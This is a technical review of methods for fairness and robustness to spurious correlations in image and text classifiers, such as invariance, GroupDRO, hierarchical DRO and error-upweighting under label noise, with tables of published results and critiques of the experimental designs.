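Suppose that annotators label every sick man correctly but only half of the sick women, and that the disease shows clearly on X-rays. If there are as many sick women as sick men and the model cannot tell a patient's sex, it estimates a 75% chance of a positive label for each sick patient and still classifies everyone correctly. If it can tell, its estimate for sick women falls to 50%, and it classifies them no better than chance. ERM can therefore lose more accuracy, and invariance can help more, when the groups are easy to separate. In an experiment with wrong labels, Jones and Glocker found no significant loss of accuracy for ERM where separability was below 0.9.

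#### How far the results generalise

However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of separability, because every pair above 0.9 comes from chest X-rays and every pair below 0.9 comes from skin or retina images. Another difference between the image types or datasets could produce the same pattern. The eleven pairs also come from only five datasets, so they are not independent tests.

The success under presentation disparities may be partly due to the blur. Only diseased patients in one group had blurred images, so blur identified both the disease and the group. The sharp images are alike in the presentation and prevalence versions, since both have lost half of the diseased patients in that group. The additional benefit must therefore come from the blurred images. An adversarial method discourages the network from using blur, because blur reveals the group, so the network must rely on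 signs of the disease itself. Real presentation disparities, such as earlier scans, may not leave such an obvious mark on the images.

The difference in prevalence was also mild. Deleting half of the diseased patients in a group halves that group's odds of disease, which lowers the log-odds by 0.7. In Waterbirds, the background changes the log-odds by 2.9 in either direction. ERM probably lost little accuracy here, so other methods had little to recover.

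According to the theory, invariance should have helped most with the annotation disparity. Wrong labels leave the images and the true prevalence unchanged, so a network could ignore the group without losing any signs of disease. The lack of benefit suggests that the training procedure failed to find features that exclude group information but keep the signs of disease. Jones and colleagues allow for this possibility, noting that features without group information do not necessarily preserve the signs of disease.

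### CIFAR-S and the cost of removing colour

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a puzzling failure of invariance. The experiment used CIFAR-S, also called CIFAR-10S, which is a modified version of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. In CIFAR-S, 95% of the training images are grey in five of the classes and 5% are grey in the other five. The test set contains every test image in both colour and grey.

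| Training | Colour test images | Grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Oversampling of rare combinations | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, two versions | 83.8%, 84.6% | 83.9%, 83.5% |
| Separate classifiers for colour and grey | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| ERM on grey images only | 93.0% | – |
| ERM on colour images only | 95.1% | – |

The network trained with ERM learned to associate colour with the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour. When tested on colour images, it was less accurate than a network trained without them. Adversarial training tries to remove this colour information, yet it lowered accuracy by another four to five points.

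*No Fair Lunch* offers an explanation. CIFAR-S has an obvious prevalence disparity, because a mostly coloured class makes up 19% of the colour images and 1% of the grey ones. It also has a presentation disparity, because turning an image grey changes how the object looks, for instance by hiding that a frog is green. The network then cannot remove all signs of colour without losing some of what identifies the object. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell colour from grey images with 82% accuracy using features from a network trained only on colour images, which had no colour shortcut to learn.

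Losing colour cues cannot explain the whole drop. The last two rows of the table show that colour adds about two points of accuracy on colour images, and a network that ignored it could reach 93.0%. Adversarial training reached about 84%, and it did not remove colour completely, since a classifier could still detect it from the features with 78.2% accuracy. Wang and colleagues' plots show that the method also mixed up the object classes, so much of the drop probably comes from the training procedure.

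This reading is compatible with the medical experiments, where invariance worked best under presentation disparities, because the blur in those experiments disappeared at test time. CIFAR-S still has both colour and grey images at test time, so it remains useful to know how colour affects an object's appearance. Only the frequency of each combination changes between training and test, which makes CIFAR-S a proportion shift in the three-factor scheme.

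The most successful method uses this information by training separate classifiers for colour and grey images on shared features, then adding their scores for each class. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the grey images with ImageNet pictures. ERM reached 79.4%, the adversarial methods 74.1% and 73.1%, and the separate classifiers 83.5%.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues cite earlier successes of invariance methods on coloured digits, where the colour does not alter the shape that defines the digit. Replacing the grey images in CIFAR-S with ones that have a coloured border would test the explanation directly, because it would keep the correlation but leave the objects unchanged.

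### The case for invariance

Defenders of invariance have a theoretical reply for the class-conditional kind, in which a model's predictions have the same distribution in both groups among patients with the same label. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) considers problems where the label causes the image, as a disease does. If a model is invariant in this sense, its expected loss is the same for sick women as for sick men, and the same for healthy women as for healthy men. A change in the share of women among the sick or the healthy therefore cannot change the average loss for either label. Makar and D'Amour also prove that, under their assumptions, the best model with this stability is invariant in this sense.

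The result applies to differences in prevalence between groups and assumes that the disease looks the same in both. It guarantees stability but not accuracy, because a model that gives every patient the same answer also meets the condition.

Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They deleted half of the positive examples from one group in both the training and test data, so there was no shift between the two. The table gives results for a Dutch census dataset and for detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) on CheXpert X-rays, both at the strongest removal settings.

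| | AUROC for the task | AUROC for recovering the group | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, ERM | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Census, same features overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Census, same features within each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema, ERM | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, same features overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
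| Edema, same features within each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

(The gap in calibration is the difference between the groups in how far the average predicted risk is from the actual rate.)

On the census data, making the features alike overall badly hurt performance, while the class-conditional version barely hurt it and reduced the gap in error rates. The X-ray results are less clear-cut. Both kinds of invariance cut the gap in error rates by roughly half or more and lowered AUROC by only 0.01, but calibration got worse. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods removed the group information only partly, which can act as a useful regulariser. That may also explain the X-ray results, since a classifier could still predict sex from the features better than chance.

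The edema results also show that ERM encoded far more about sex than the task required. This is a reason to try to reduce that information, but not to eliminate it. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, argues that encoding a patient's group is not in itself unfair. For groups with poor accuracy, it recommends balanced ERM, targeted data collection and checks for biased labels.

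Under a presentation disparity, class-conditional invariance can hide real differences between groups. If sick women in the data have milder disease than sick men, making features equal within the label "sick" would hide the difference in severity. The causal direction also matters. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) associates class-conditional invariance with labels that cause the image, and equal features overall with inputs that cause the label. The paper finds that when several parts of the data change together, such constraints leave only inadequate or trivial predictors.

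Parikh and colleagues think invariance can be useful when disease prevalence is nearly equal across groups, or when images from a new source, such as a replacement scanner, have no labels. A correction that works at one hospital may still not work at another. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that removing demographic shortcuts made models fairer on data like their training data, but not under distribution shift.

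## When the labelled groups are wrong or change inside

Balancing and invariance methods need someone to choose the groups, and the obvious choice can be wrong. One chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Researchers rebalanced the training data by sex and altered the parts of the X-rays that differ between men and women, but neither change closed the gap. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model was using these objects as signs of disease. The model was equally accurate for both sexes on test data balanced for these objects.

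In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around this case. Every image has a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute that stands in for sex. The second attribute divides the training data into two halves. The spurious attribute matches the label 95% of the time in one half and 80% of the time in the other. In the test set, all eight combinations of the three are equally common.

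| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Odd or even | Black or white background | Red or green digit |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

On the digits, ERM's accuracy was 94.3% for validation data similar to the training data, but 69.8% for the test set. On CheXpert, it fell from 89.8% to 65.9%.

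The validation data also showed a gap of 3 to 12 points between the two values of the second attribute. A network that used only the spurious attribute would score 95% in one half and 80% in the other, even if the second attribute had no effect on the network. Someone who saw the gap might still try to close it by balancing the second attribute.

### Groupings that help and groupings that don't

Alloula and colleagues tried GroupDRO and group resampling with 15 ways of dividing the data into groups. The second attribute splits the test set into two halves, and the table gives accuracy on the worse half, averaged over both methods and all four datasets. The last column measures how far the reweighted training mix is from the test mix.

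| Groups defined by | Accuracy on the worse half | Gap between halves | Distance from test mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 | 0.527 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 | 0.527 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 | 0.527 |
| Spurious attribute alone | 69.6% | 7.4 | 0.527 |
| Random assignment | 69.3% | 7.5 | 0.527 |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 | 0.113 |
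| Attribute matches label or not | 77.2% | 4.0 | 0.113 |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 | 0.000 |

Grouping by the spurious attribute and the label helped the worse half most, raising its accuracy by seven points, while grouping by the second attribute did not help.

Alloula and colleagues also claim that wrong groupings do harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. The drops in the table are about one point, with standard deviations of about two. They report that grouping by the second attribute lowered performance in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and method. But the label and both attributes were already split evenly in training, so resampling by the second attribute leaves the mix unchanged. Any loss must come from the method itself or from chance. They also tuned the main settings for ERM and kept them for the other methods, which puts GroupDRO at a disadvantage because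 it often needs a much stronger ℓ2 penalty.

Two methods that change the model instead of the weights showed clearer signs of harm. One trains a separate classifier for each group, as Wang and colleagues did on CIFAR-S, and the other aligns the groups' features within each label. Alignment lowered AUROC on the digits by 0.14 when the groups were based on the second attribute, but separate classifiers for patients with and without pacemakers raised AUROC on CheXpert by 0.07.

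### Why the choice of grouping matters

Group weights can scale a whole group up or down, but they can't change the mix inside it. If all women form one group, its weight scales the matched and mismatched examples by the same factor, so the spurious attribute predicts the label within that group as well as before.

Alloula and colleagues turn this into a number. If p_c is the share of combination c after reweighting, the distance from the test mix is

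Σ_c (1/8) · ln[(1/8) / p_c]

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when all eight combinations are equally common. (The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give 0.344 for the original training data, but its published values match the formula above.)

Grouping by the spurious attribute and the label doesn't bring the distance to zero. With equal group weights, the spurious attribute matches the label in 73% of one half of the data and in 36% of the other. A network that can tell the halves apart can still use the spurious attribute by treating it differently in each. Alloula and colleagues explain the remaining distance by a new correlation between the second attribute and the label, but in their figures each value of the second attribute is equally common under both labels. Adding the second attribute to the grouping removes the remaining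 distance.

The distance correlated strongly with test performance (coefficients of 0.73 to 0.97). But nearly all the distances are close to either 0.11 or 0.53, so the correlation adds little to the finding that groupings work only if they separate matched from mismatched examples.

The explanation doesn't extend to JTT, which uses groups only to choose its settings. On CheXpert, JTT reached an AUROC of 0.791 whether Alloula and colleagues chose its settings by the second attribute or by the spurious attribute and the label. Choosing by all eight combinations gave 0.682, below ERM's 0.740. The rarest combinations each make up 1.25% of the training mix, in a dataset of only 3,225 images, so validation accuracy for some of the eight groups must have been very noisy.

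In a follow-up on subgroup balance, Alloula and colleagues studied when a group needs more data of its own. Across three datasets and architectures, this need correlated strongly with the distance between the groups in the pretrained features. That distance can help predict when excluding a group will hurt performance, but it doesn't show which groups to balance to break a spurious correlation. For example, red and green digits are easy to tell apart, yet balancing them achieves nothing.

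### Noisy and finer annotations

Splitting groups further did not noticeably reduce accuracy. When Alloula and colleagues randomly divided each combination of spurious attribute and label in two, accuracy on the worse half was 77.8%, almost the same as before. Using CivilComments' own finer categories, such as mentions of men instead of any mention of gender, also made no significant difference. When in doubt, it therefore seems safer to split groups than to merge them, at least while each group still has enough examples.

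GroupDRO and resampling also tolerated errors in the group annotations. Performance fell once more than 10% were wrong, but even with 50% noise, accuracy on the worse half was 74.1%, higher than ERM's.

That result depends on the kind of noise. In the paper's calculations, wrong annotations are drawn at random according to the original group frequencies, so few examples are put in a rare group by mistake. When half of the annotations are redrawn this way, 53% of the examples recorded in a rare group still belong there. Weighting the groups equally then raises the mismatched share of the data from 12.5% to 31%, compared with 50% when every annotation is correct.

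Noise that flips the attribute is much worse for small groups. If annotators recorded the wrong background for 10% of the Waterbirds images, about 106 waterbirds on water would join the 50 correctly recorded waterbirds on land, and 68% of that group would be wrong. If the same 10% of annotations were redrawn from the group frequencies, only about 10% of the group would be wrong. This difference may explain why Stromberg and colleagues found reweighting and downsampling vulnerable to annotation noise, while the methods here look fairly robust.

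### More than one misleading attribute

A grouping can also be correct but incomplete. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, documented in 2023, in which making a model rely less on one shortcut makes it rely more on another.

For example, suppose that a background and a watermark each match the label in 95% of images, independently of each other within each class. A network that already uses the background gains no accuracy from the watermark, because the best rule that uses both is still right 95% of the time. Balancing the backgrounds makes the background alone right only half the time. Using the watermark then raises accuracy to 95%, so training strongly favours learning it.

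Annotating more attributes helps only if somebody thinks of the right ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a theoretical result that training data alone cannot show which feature will stay reliable, since two causal models can produce the same data but differ on which feature that is. One alternative is to edit the inputs, for example by replacing the background or removing the watermark, and train the network to give the same answer. The network can still use any shortcut that nobody edits.

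### Letting each group's contents move

Even the right groups can change inside. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend GroupDRO to cover this. Hierarchical DRO looks for the model that minimises

max over q and Q of Σ_g q_g · (average loss under Q_g), with W∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g

Here P_g is the distribution of group g in training, Q_g is its distribution in use, and the q_g are the group shares, which may take any values. The constraint means that moving each example by at most ε_g, without changing its label, can turn P_g into Q_g. If every ε_g is zero, this is GroupDRO. Jo and colleagues chose a distance based on movement because sets defined by a divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler one above, can only reweight the training examples, not add new pictures.

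They measure movement in the network's features, just before the last layer. If z_i is the feature vector of example i, the quantity they actually minimise is

max over q of Σ_g q_g · average over i in g of [ max of ℓ(z, y_i) over all z with ‖z − z_i‖ ≤ ε_g ]

where ℓ(z, y) is the loss when the last layer receives z. This is an upper bound on the original objective, since some of the points z may not correspond to any real image. Jo and colleagues expect the difference to be small, but that rests on an assumption about how features are distributed, which they don't prove.

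At each training step, the algorithm draws an example and moves its features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, pulling them back if they leave the ball. It then updates the group weights as in GroupDRO, and then the network with an ordinary gradient step.

The radius is ε/√n_g, so smaller groups get a larger radius. At the largest ε that Jo and colleagues tried on Waterbirds, the radius is 0.38 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for landbirds on land.

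*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also searches for the worst group weights and, within each group, the worst nearby distribution. *TPO* (2026) adds a third level for training language models on human preferences, where both the prompts and the judgements within a group may change.

### Tests in which a rare group changes

Jo and colleagues changed one rare group between training and test in each of three datasets. In CMNIST, a set of coloured digits, they rotated the red digits from 5 to 9 by 90 degrees in the test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore them in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without the change.

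| | GroupDRO, unchanged | GroupDRO, changed | Hierarchical DRO, unchanged | Hierarchical DRO, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The Waterbirds row needed a correction because the original dataset mislabels three landbirds as waterbirds, as does the species list mentioned at the start. With the original labels, GroupDRO scores only 90.6%, and changing the species appears to improve its score.

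The change lowered GroupDRO's score by 2 points on Waterbirds and almost 30 on CelebA. The drops probably differ because of what remained in each training set. Waterbirds still had seabirds over water, so the network learned that seabirds are waterbirds. In CelebA, every remaining man with glasses had hair that wasn't blond, so glasses on a man perfectly predicted "not blond", which is wrong for blond men with glasses. Heatmaps of the images GroupDRO got wrong are consistent with this, showing that the network concentrated on the face or the glasses instead of the hair. The CelebA test combines a within-group shift with a new spurious correlation, and someone who had labelled which people wore glasses could have treated it as a missing group.

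Hierarchical DRO recovered 12 of those 30 points. A version with one radius for all the data and no group weights did much worse on both Waterbirds and CelebA at every radius, so the group structure matters.

### What learning the radii adds

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, repeated the CMNIST and CelebA tests and added one on CivilComments. There, the toxic comments that mention Black people never mention white people in training and always do in the test. Their own method learns the radii in two nested problems:

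- The inner problem fits the last layer to the training data by hierarchical DRO.
- The outer problem chooses the radii, a limit on how unequal the group weights may become, and the feature layers, so as to minimise the worst-group loss on validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy | CMNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 72.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
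| Nested method, all radii zero | 73.9% | 77.0% | 57.9% |
| Nested method, settings from a grid search | 73.7% | 82.1% | 57.9% |
| Nested method, one learned setting for all radii | 74.0% | 81.8% | 59.5% |
| Nested method, a learned radius per group | 74.2% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

The third row shows the nested method with no radius. It still beats hierarchical DRO on all three datasets, by 17 points on CivilComments. Adding learned radii improves the result by about five points on CelebA and almost nothing on the other two datasets. Learning the radii also gives no clear gain in accuracy over choosing them by grid search.

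The CelebA figures are imprecise because only 116 blond men remain in the test set after the change, so at 80% accuracy the sampling error is nearly four points. Hierarchical DRO leads GroupDRO by 12 points in one paper and 13 in the other, but both used the same 116 images, so the two results are not fully independent. CMNIST leaves little room to improve. Jo and colleagues follow the usual design, in which a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that judges digits by shape cannot get much above 75%.

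Learning the radii avoids repeated training, but it doesn't always save time. One run of the nested method took 129 seconds on CelebA, compared with 3,145 for one run of hierarchical DRO. On CMNIST, the nested method took 6,674 seconds and hierarchical DRO took 405. Shen and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for hierarchical DRO, which would bring its total time on CMNIST to about that of one nested run.

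#### What the validation data contribute

Most of the improvement probably comes from the validation data, which the method uses for training as well as tuning. The held-out data shape the features rather than the last layer, which is roughly the reverse of DFR. The method also needs a group annotation for every validation example.

In two of the three tests, the validation data also show the change. Shen and colleagues rotated the rare CMNIST digits in both the validation and test sets because results had varied too much between runs. On CivilComments, they left the validation group of 533 comments unchanged. About 41% of the comments from this group in the original training set mention white people, so the validation set probably contains over 200 comments of the kind used in the test.

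Including the change in the validation data used for model selection can make a large difference, even if the training data don't include it. GroupDRO scored 65.9% on CMNIST when Jo and colleagues rotated only the test digits, and 71.3% when Shen and colleagues rotated the validation digits too. Hierarchical DRO's lead shrank from 5.9 points to 1.4.

CelebA is the fairest test because its validation set has 172 blond men, none of whom wear glasses. But on CelebA the method cannot learn the radii from the change they are meant to guard against. The paper's theoretical guarantee has the same limit, because it applies to new data from the distribution that supplied the training and validation sets. Its error terms also grow as the smallest validation group shrinks.

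A comparison with GroupDRO trained on both sets, or with DFR refitted on the validation data, would show how much the nesting itself contributes. Shen and colleagues compare only with a version of DFR refitted on training data. They say this gives the methods equal access to group annotations, but their own method trains on the validation annotations.

### Whether a radius matches real changes

For a two-class problem with a linear last layer, Shen and colleagues derive the worst case exactly. If m is an example's margin and w the vector of the last layer's coefficients, the logistic loss becomes

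log(1 + exp(−(m − ε_g · ‖w‖)))

The radius thus effectively reduces the margin, as a large example weight does. But the reduction from the radius grows with the coefficients instead of staying fixed, which may be why the radius remains useful in networks that fit every training example.

The formula also shows that the radius has little to do with glasses or seabirds. In a group whose examples share a label, the worst movement takes every example straight towards the decision boundary. Putting glasses on a man would move his features in some other direction, and the movement would differ from man to man. The method gives small groups a larger safety margin, which covers a real change only if that change lowers the margin by less than the handicap.

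The effect of a given radius also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the last layer's coefficients by ten leaves every prediction the same, but makes the radius a tenth as effective. It would be more direct to measure how far glasses move the features of people in other groups and use that distance to set the radius for blond men.

Jo and colleagues choose ε by simulating a change within the training data. They project each group's features onto a line, hold out the top or bottom fifth, and pick the ε that gives the best accuracy on the held-out part of the rare group. On Waterbirds, one end of the line has mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones, so the split captures a real difference. This method needs no examples of the future change, but it measures accuracy on only 11 images, a fifth of the 56 waterbirds on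 land.

Shen and colleagues found radii unhelpful in a version of their method for data without group annotations, in which a second network estimates each training example's group. On CMNIST, learned radii fell to zero from every starting value and fixed radii lowered accuracy, so the researchers left radii out. With group annotations for 3% of the validation data, this version reached 68.2% on CivilComments, nearly nine points more than any version with full annotations. The second network's group estimates could be quite inaccurate without much loss in worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

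## What wrong labels do to methods that upweight errors

JTT and LfF give more weight to examples that a network gets wrong, whereas research on noisy labels recommends giving them less. A network usually learns common patterns before it memorises exceptions, so a high loss suggests that the label may be wrong. In co-teaching, for instance, two networks train together on low-loss examples.

LfF trains its first network to neglect rare groups, using a loss function that Zhang and Sabuncu designed in 2018 to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Noise-robust training can therefore harm rare groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested such training on CIFAR-10 images with a minority group that made up 30% of the data. Calibration for the majority group held up when fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the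 minority group was sensitive even to low error rates.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-class training set has 9,500 majority examples, whose attribute matches their true label, and 500 minority examples, whose attribute doesn't. Annotators flip 10% of the labels at random, and JTT's first model predicts from the attribute alone.

| | Correct label | Flipped label | First model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
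| Majority | 8,550 | 950 | the 950 flipped |
| Minority | 450 | 50 | the 450 correct |

The error set has 1,400 examples, and 950 of them (68%) are mislabelled. It excludes the 50 minority examples with flipped labels because their wrong labels match the attribute. With a first model like this, mislabelled examples outnumber the useful ones as soon as the noise rate exceeds the minority's share of the data, which is 5% here.

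JTT then repeats each example in the error set λ times. The majority group then has 8,550 correct labels and 950 · λ wrong ones, so the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones when λ exceeds 9. This threshold falls to 4 at 20% noise and 2.3 at 30%. Every upweighted example has a label that contradicts its attribute, so a large λ teaches the second model to predict the opposite of the label the attribute suggests. The model would classify the minority group correctly but misclassify the majority.

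### Selecting by uncertainty

*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) tests this by flipping training labels at random. Its method, entropy-based debiasing (END), upweights examples on which the first network is uncertain. SSA, another method in the comparison, uses a small annotated set to predict each example's attribute and then runs GroupDRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

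| Flipped labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, LfF | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
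| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

Label noise hardly affects ERM, so it mainly damages the correction. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, JTT's average accuracy was 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The second network must have learned the wrong answer for most images in the common groups, as the worked example predicts. LfF avoided this collapse on Waterbirds, but even without noise it had gained little over ERM there. On CelebA, its 30-point gain over ERM disappeared at 10% noise.

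JTT would probably do less badly than this collapse suggests if the validation labels were correct. Liu and colleagues point out that an upweight factor of 1 makes JTT the same as ERM, so with enough annotated validation data it should do no worse than ERM. Oh and colleagues kept the original set-up, which was designed for clean labels. Retuning on a clean validation set should give a smaller factor, but that would give up most of JTT's benefit.

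Results on text are similar. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) flipped labels in MultiNLI and found that JTT did poorly even at a low noise rate.

#### Why uncertainty can help

Unlike the loss, a network's uncertainty about an image does not depend on the recorded label. If an annotator records a landbird on land as a waterbird, and the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 but the entropy, which measures uncertainty, is only 0.08 bits. A correctly labelled waterbird on land gives the network conflicting clues. If the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Ranking by loss therefore puts the mislabelled image ahead of the rare one, and ranking by entropy reverses the order.

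END has four steps:

1. Train a first network with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, 2 − 2p, and a penalty on overconfident predictions.
2. Average the predictions of several snapshots of that network, and compute the entropy for each training example.
3. Select the examples with unusually high entropy.
4. Repeat them in the training data for a second, ordinary network.

Oh and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear problem, wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole. Wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples.

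The argument holds only if the first network has learned something about the bird. The network in the worked example follows the attribute alone, so it would be just as confident about a waterbird on land as about a landbird on land. The proof avoids this case by assuming that the input has many informative features. Another problem arises when a network memorises its wrong labels, because its predictions for those examples temporarily become highly uncertain as they change. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, rare groups made up to 30% of the examples END selected, compared with 5% of the training set, so most selected examples still came from common groups.

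Artificial noise is easier to study than real mistakes, so Oh and colleagues also included data on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where the measurements themselves are noisy. On one dataset, the worst-group squared error was 0.86 for ERM, 1.20 when they oversampled the examples with the largest errors, and 0.79 for END. The difference between ERM and END is within the variation between runs.

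### Correcting labels before retraining

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) clean the labels before applying an error-based method. They give each example the majority label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If the neighbours all belong to the same true class and 30% of their labels are wrong, a vote of five is wrong 16% of the time, and a vote of 25 is wrong about 2% of the time.

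They combined this with two methods that retrain only the last layer. RAD fits a strongly penalised classifier to the features and upweights the examples it misclassifies. SELF, a variant by LaBonte and colleagues, adjusts the last layer using only misclassified examples, here those with the highest loss.

The features in these experiments came from a network trained on correct labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of RAD with label correction (kNN-RAD), using noisy labels throughout training. It also introduced a new method, POTER. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

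| Flipped labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF, clean features | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD, clean features | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| kNN-RAD, clean features | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| kNN-RAD, noise throughout | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER, noise throughout | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

SELF fails fastest because it trains only on the error set. If the network classifies most birds correctly, nearly every example in that set is mislabeled.

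Label correction works well as long as the features separate the two kinds of bird. If a waterbird on land has features similar to those of landbirds on land, the nearest-neighbor vote relabels it as a landbird, which removes one of the examples the method is meant to find. Noise in the features makes this more likely, which may explain the 18-point difference between the two kNN-RAD results at 30% label noise. The clean-feature results also benefit from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, half of which Stromberg and colleagues used for retraining. On CelebA, where the validation set is not balanced, kNN-RAD still reached 79.5% at 30% label noise with clean features, while plain RAD fell to zero at 20%.

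#### Comparing training examples with a trusted set

POTER uses a reference set of validation examples rather than the network's errors. The reference examples have correct labels and group annotations, and most or all of them come from the rare groups. POTER then computes optimal transport, the way to move the training examples' weight onto the reference examples that minimizes the average squared distance the weight moves in feature space. Weight can move only between examples with the same recorded label.

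The solution gives every training example i a number f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight. The example's weight in training is

exp(−f_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(−f_j / τ)

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. A landbird on land recorded as a waterbird has to match the reference waterbirds on land. It looks different from them, so f_i is high and its weight is low. A typical waterbird on water gets a low weight too, because its background differs. With clean labels, waterbirds on land received about 10 times the average weight and landbirds on land about 0.3 times.

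POTER takes its features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, before any training on the noisy labels. This may account for much of its stability, but it also means the method depends on pretrained features that separate the classes. The main noise comparison omits an obvious competitor, refitting the last layer on the same clean validation set.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a clean annotated set, and chooses training weights by their estimated effect on the model's performance on that set. Nearly all mislabelled examples from the rare groups received weights close to zero. The paper recommends that anyone with a limited annotation budget spend more of it on the quality of the annotated set.

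### Group weights when the groups are known

Known groups remove the need to search for errors, but they don't always protect against noise. Suppose each label in a two-class problem has the same chance η of being flipped. A classifier with a true error rate of e_g on group g then has a measured error rate of

η + (1 − 2η) · e_g

At 10% noise, a true error rate of 40% becomes 42%. The formula is the same for every group, so the classifier with the lowest worst-group error on correct labels also has the lowest on noisy ones, given unlimited data. The experiments show how far real training departs from this:

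| Worst-group accuracy | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group weights on last layer | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds, group subsampling on last layer | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO on whole network | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| CelebA, group weights on last layer | 86.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| CelebA, group subsampling on last layer | 85.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 83.1% |
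| CelebA, GroupDRO on whole network | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |

The last-layer results come from Stromberg and colleagues, and the GroupDRO results come from Jo and colleagues. The comparison is uneven because the last-layer methods had clean features and a single layer can memorise only a few wrong labels.

How the groups are recorded may matter as well. The formula assumes that a wrong label leaves an example in its true group, but groups usually combine the recorded label with the attribute, so mislabelled landbirds can outnumber the rare waterbirds in the group recorded as waterbirds on land. With 10% noise in the Waterbirds training set and equal group weights, 47% of the weight on landbirds on land would go to mislabelled examples. In the validation data that Stromberg and colleagues used, where waterbirds on land are less rare, the share would be about 22%. GroupDRO could make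 this worse by moving still more weight to the contaminated group, because its loss would be high.

Jo and colleagues suggest that methods that run GroupDRO on estimated groups share GroupDRO's weakness. The earlier results for SSA only partly support this, since SSA still reached 74.7% on Waterbirds at 30% noise.

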